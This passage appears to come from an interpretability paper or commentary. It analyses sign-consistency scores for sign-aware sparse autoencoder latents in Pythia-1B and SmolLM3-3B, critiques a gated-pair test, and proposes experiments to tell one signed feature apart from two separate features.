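Wieciech and colleagues tested what the two sides of each latent do inside the model by setting the latent to seven values, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and recording how the model's next-token predictions changed. For 146 latents, they compared the effects of the two extreme values over the whole vocabulary. The sign-consistency score is the negative of the correlation between these two effects. It is 1 if the positive value raises exactly the tokens that the negative value lowers, and by proportional amounts.

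| Edit | Sign-consistency score |
|---|---|
| Sign-aware latents, Pythia-1B | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| Sign-aware latents, SmolLM3-3B | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Random directions, edits of equal size | −0.49 to −0.35 |
| Pairs of nearly opposite gated latents | −0.71 to −0.38 |

The average over all sign-aware latents was 0.83, so two sides that looked unrelated to the judges usually had opposite effects on the output. For the random directions, both edits tended to disturb the model in a similar way.

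We can relate the score to how later layers use the axis. Suppose the latent s starts at zero, and one edit moves it to +1 and the other to −1.

| How later layers read the axis | Score |
|---|---|
| one linear reader | 1 |
| two ReLU readers with unrelated effects | 0 |
| one reader that ignores the sign | −1 |

High scores therefore point towards a single linear reader, but the contrast in the experiment was weaker than in this table because the latents were already active in the test passages. If s starts at 0.8, moving it to +1 strengthens the cat reader slightly. Moving it to −1 switches the cat reader off and the car reader on. Both edits change the cat reader's output, in opposite directions, and this alone gives a score of

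0.8/√(0.8² + 1²) = 0.62.

If the two readers are equally strong, the score approaches 0.71 as the starting value approaches +1. The lowest average for SmolLM3-3B, 0.52 at the attention output, is therefore compatible with two separate readers. The Pythia-1B scores are too high for two equally strong readers, but readers of unequal strength could produce them.

A high score could also come from an edit's direct effect on the output. A vector added at any of the three sites stays in the residual stream and reaches the model's final readout by a nearly linear path. This path gives positive and negative edits opposite effects even if some later layers process the two sides separately. Random directions have this path too, so it can't explain the scores by itself. It could explain them if the learned directions have stronger direct effects on the output than random ones do.

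Wieciech and colleagues conclude from the gated pairs that two "opposite" nonnegative latents don't form one axis, but these are the wrong kind of pair to test that. If the atoms were exactly u and −u, raising one latent and lowering the other would move the activation along u, just as changing a signed latent does, and edits of the same size would have the same effect. The negative scores suggest that the chosen pairs didn't share an axis, which doesn't show that two latents describe a shared axis worse than one signed latent does.

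One could test for separate readers by taking passages where s is near zero and changing s in small steps. With one linear reader, the effect on each token would follow a straight line through zero, while with two ReLU readers, the effect on a "cat" token would be flat on one side of zero and rise on the other. The seven values in the experiment could show such a bend, but the dose-response statistic measures whether the effects keep the same order as the values, so a bent line can pass as well as a straight one.

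### Inputs and later layers

Inputs from along the whole axis would give better evidence than the extremes alone. If s represents temperature, passages about cool and warm weather should fall between those about freezing and hot weather. If s instead combines separate cat and car features, weaker activations should come from fainter or less certain mentions of cats or cars, with no series of intermediate cases connecting the two.

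Inputs with both properties are especially useful for distinguishing two features from one signed variable. A passage can mention both a cat and a car, whereas pressure can't be too low and too high at once. If the cat and car features are an antipodal pair and both are active at the same token, their contributions cancel, and later layers that depend on this axis should behave as if neither were present. A researcher could test for this failure, and finding it would favour two features.

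A researcher can use the later layers' weights to find which neurons respond to each side, but the model may still use two separate neurons to represent one signed variable. For example, one neuron can compute ReLU(s) and another ReLU(−s), and the next layer can subtract the second from the first to recover s. To establish that the model treats cat and car as two features, a researcher has to follow both outputs further and find that they affect different things.
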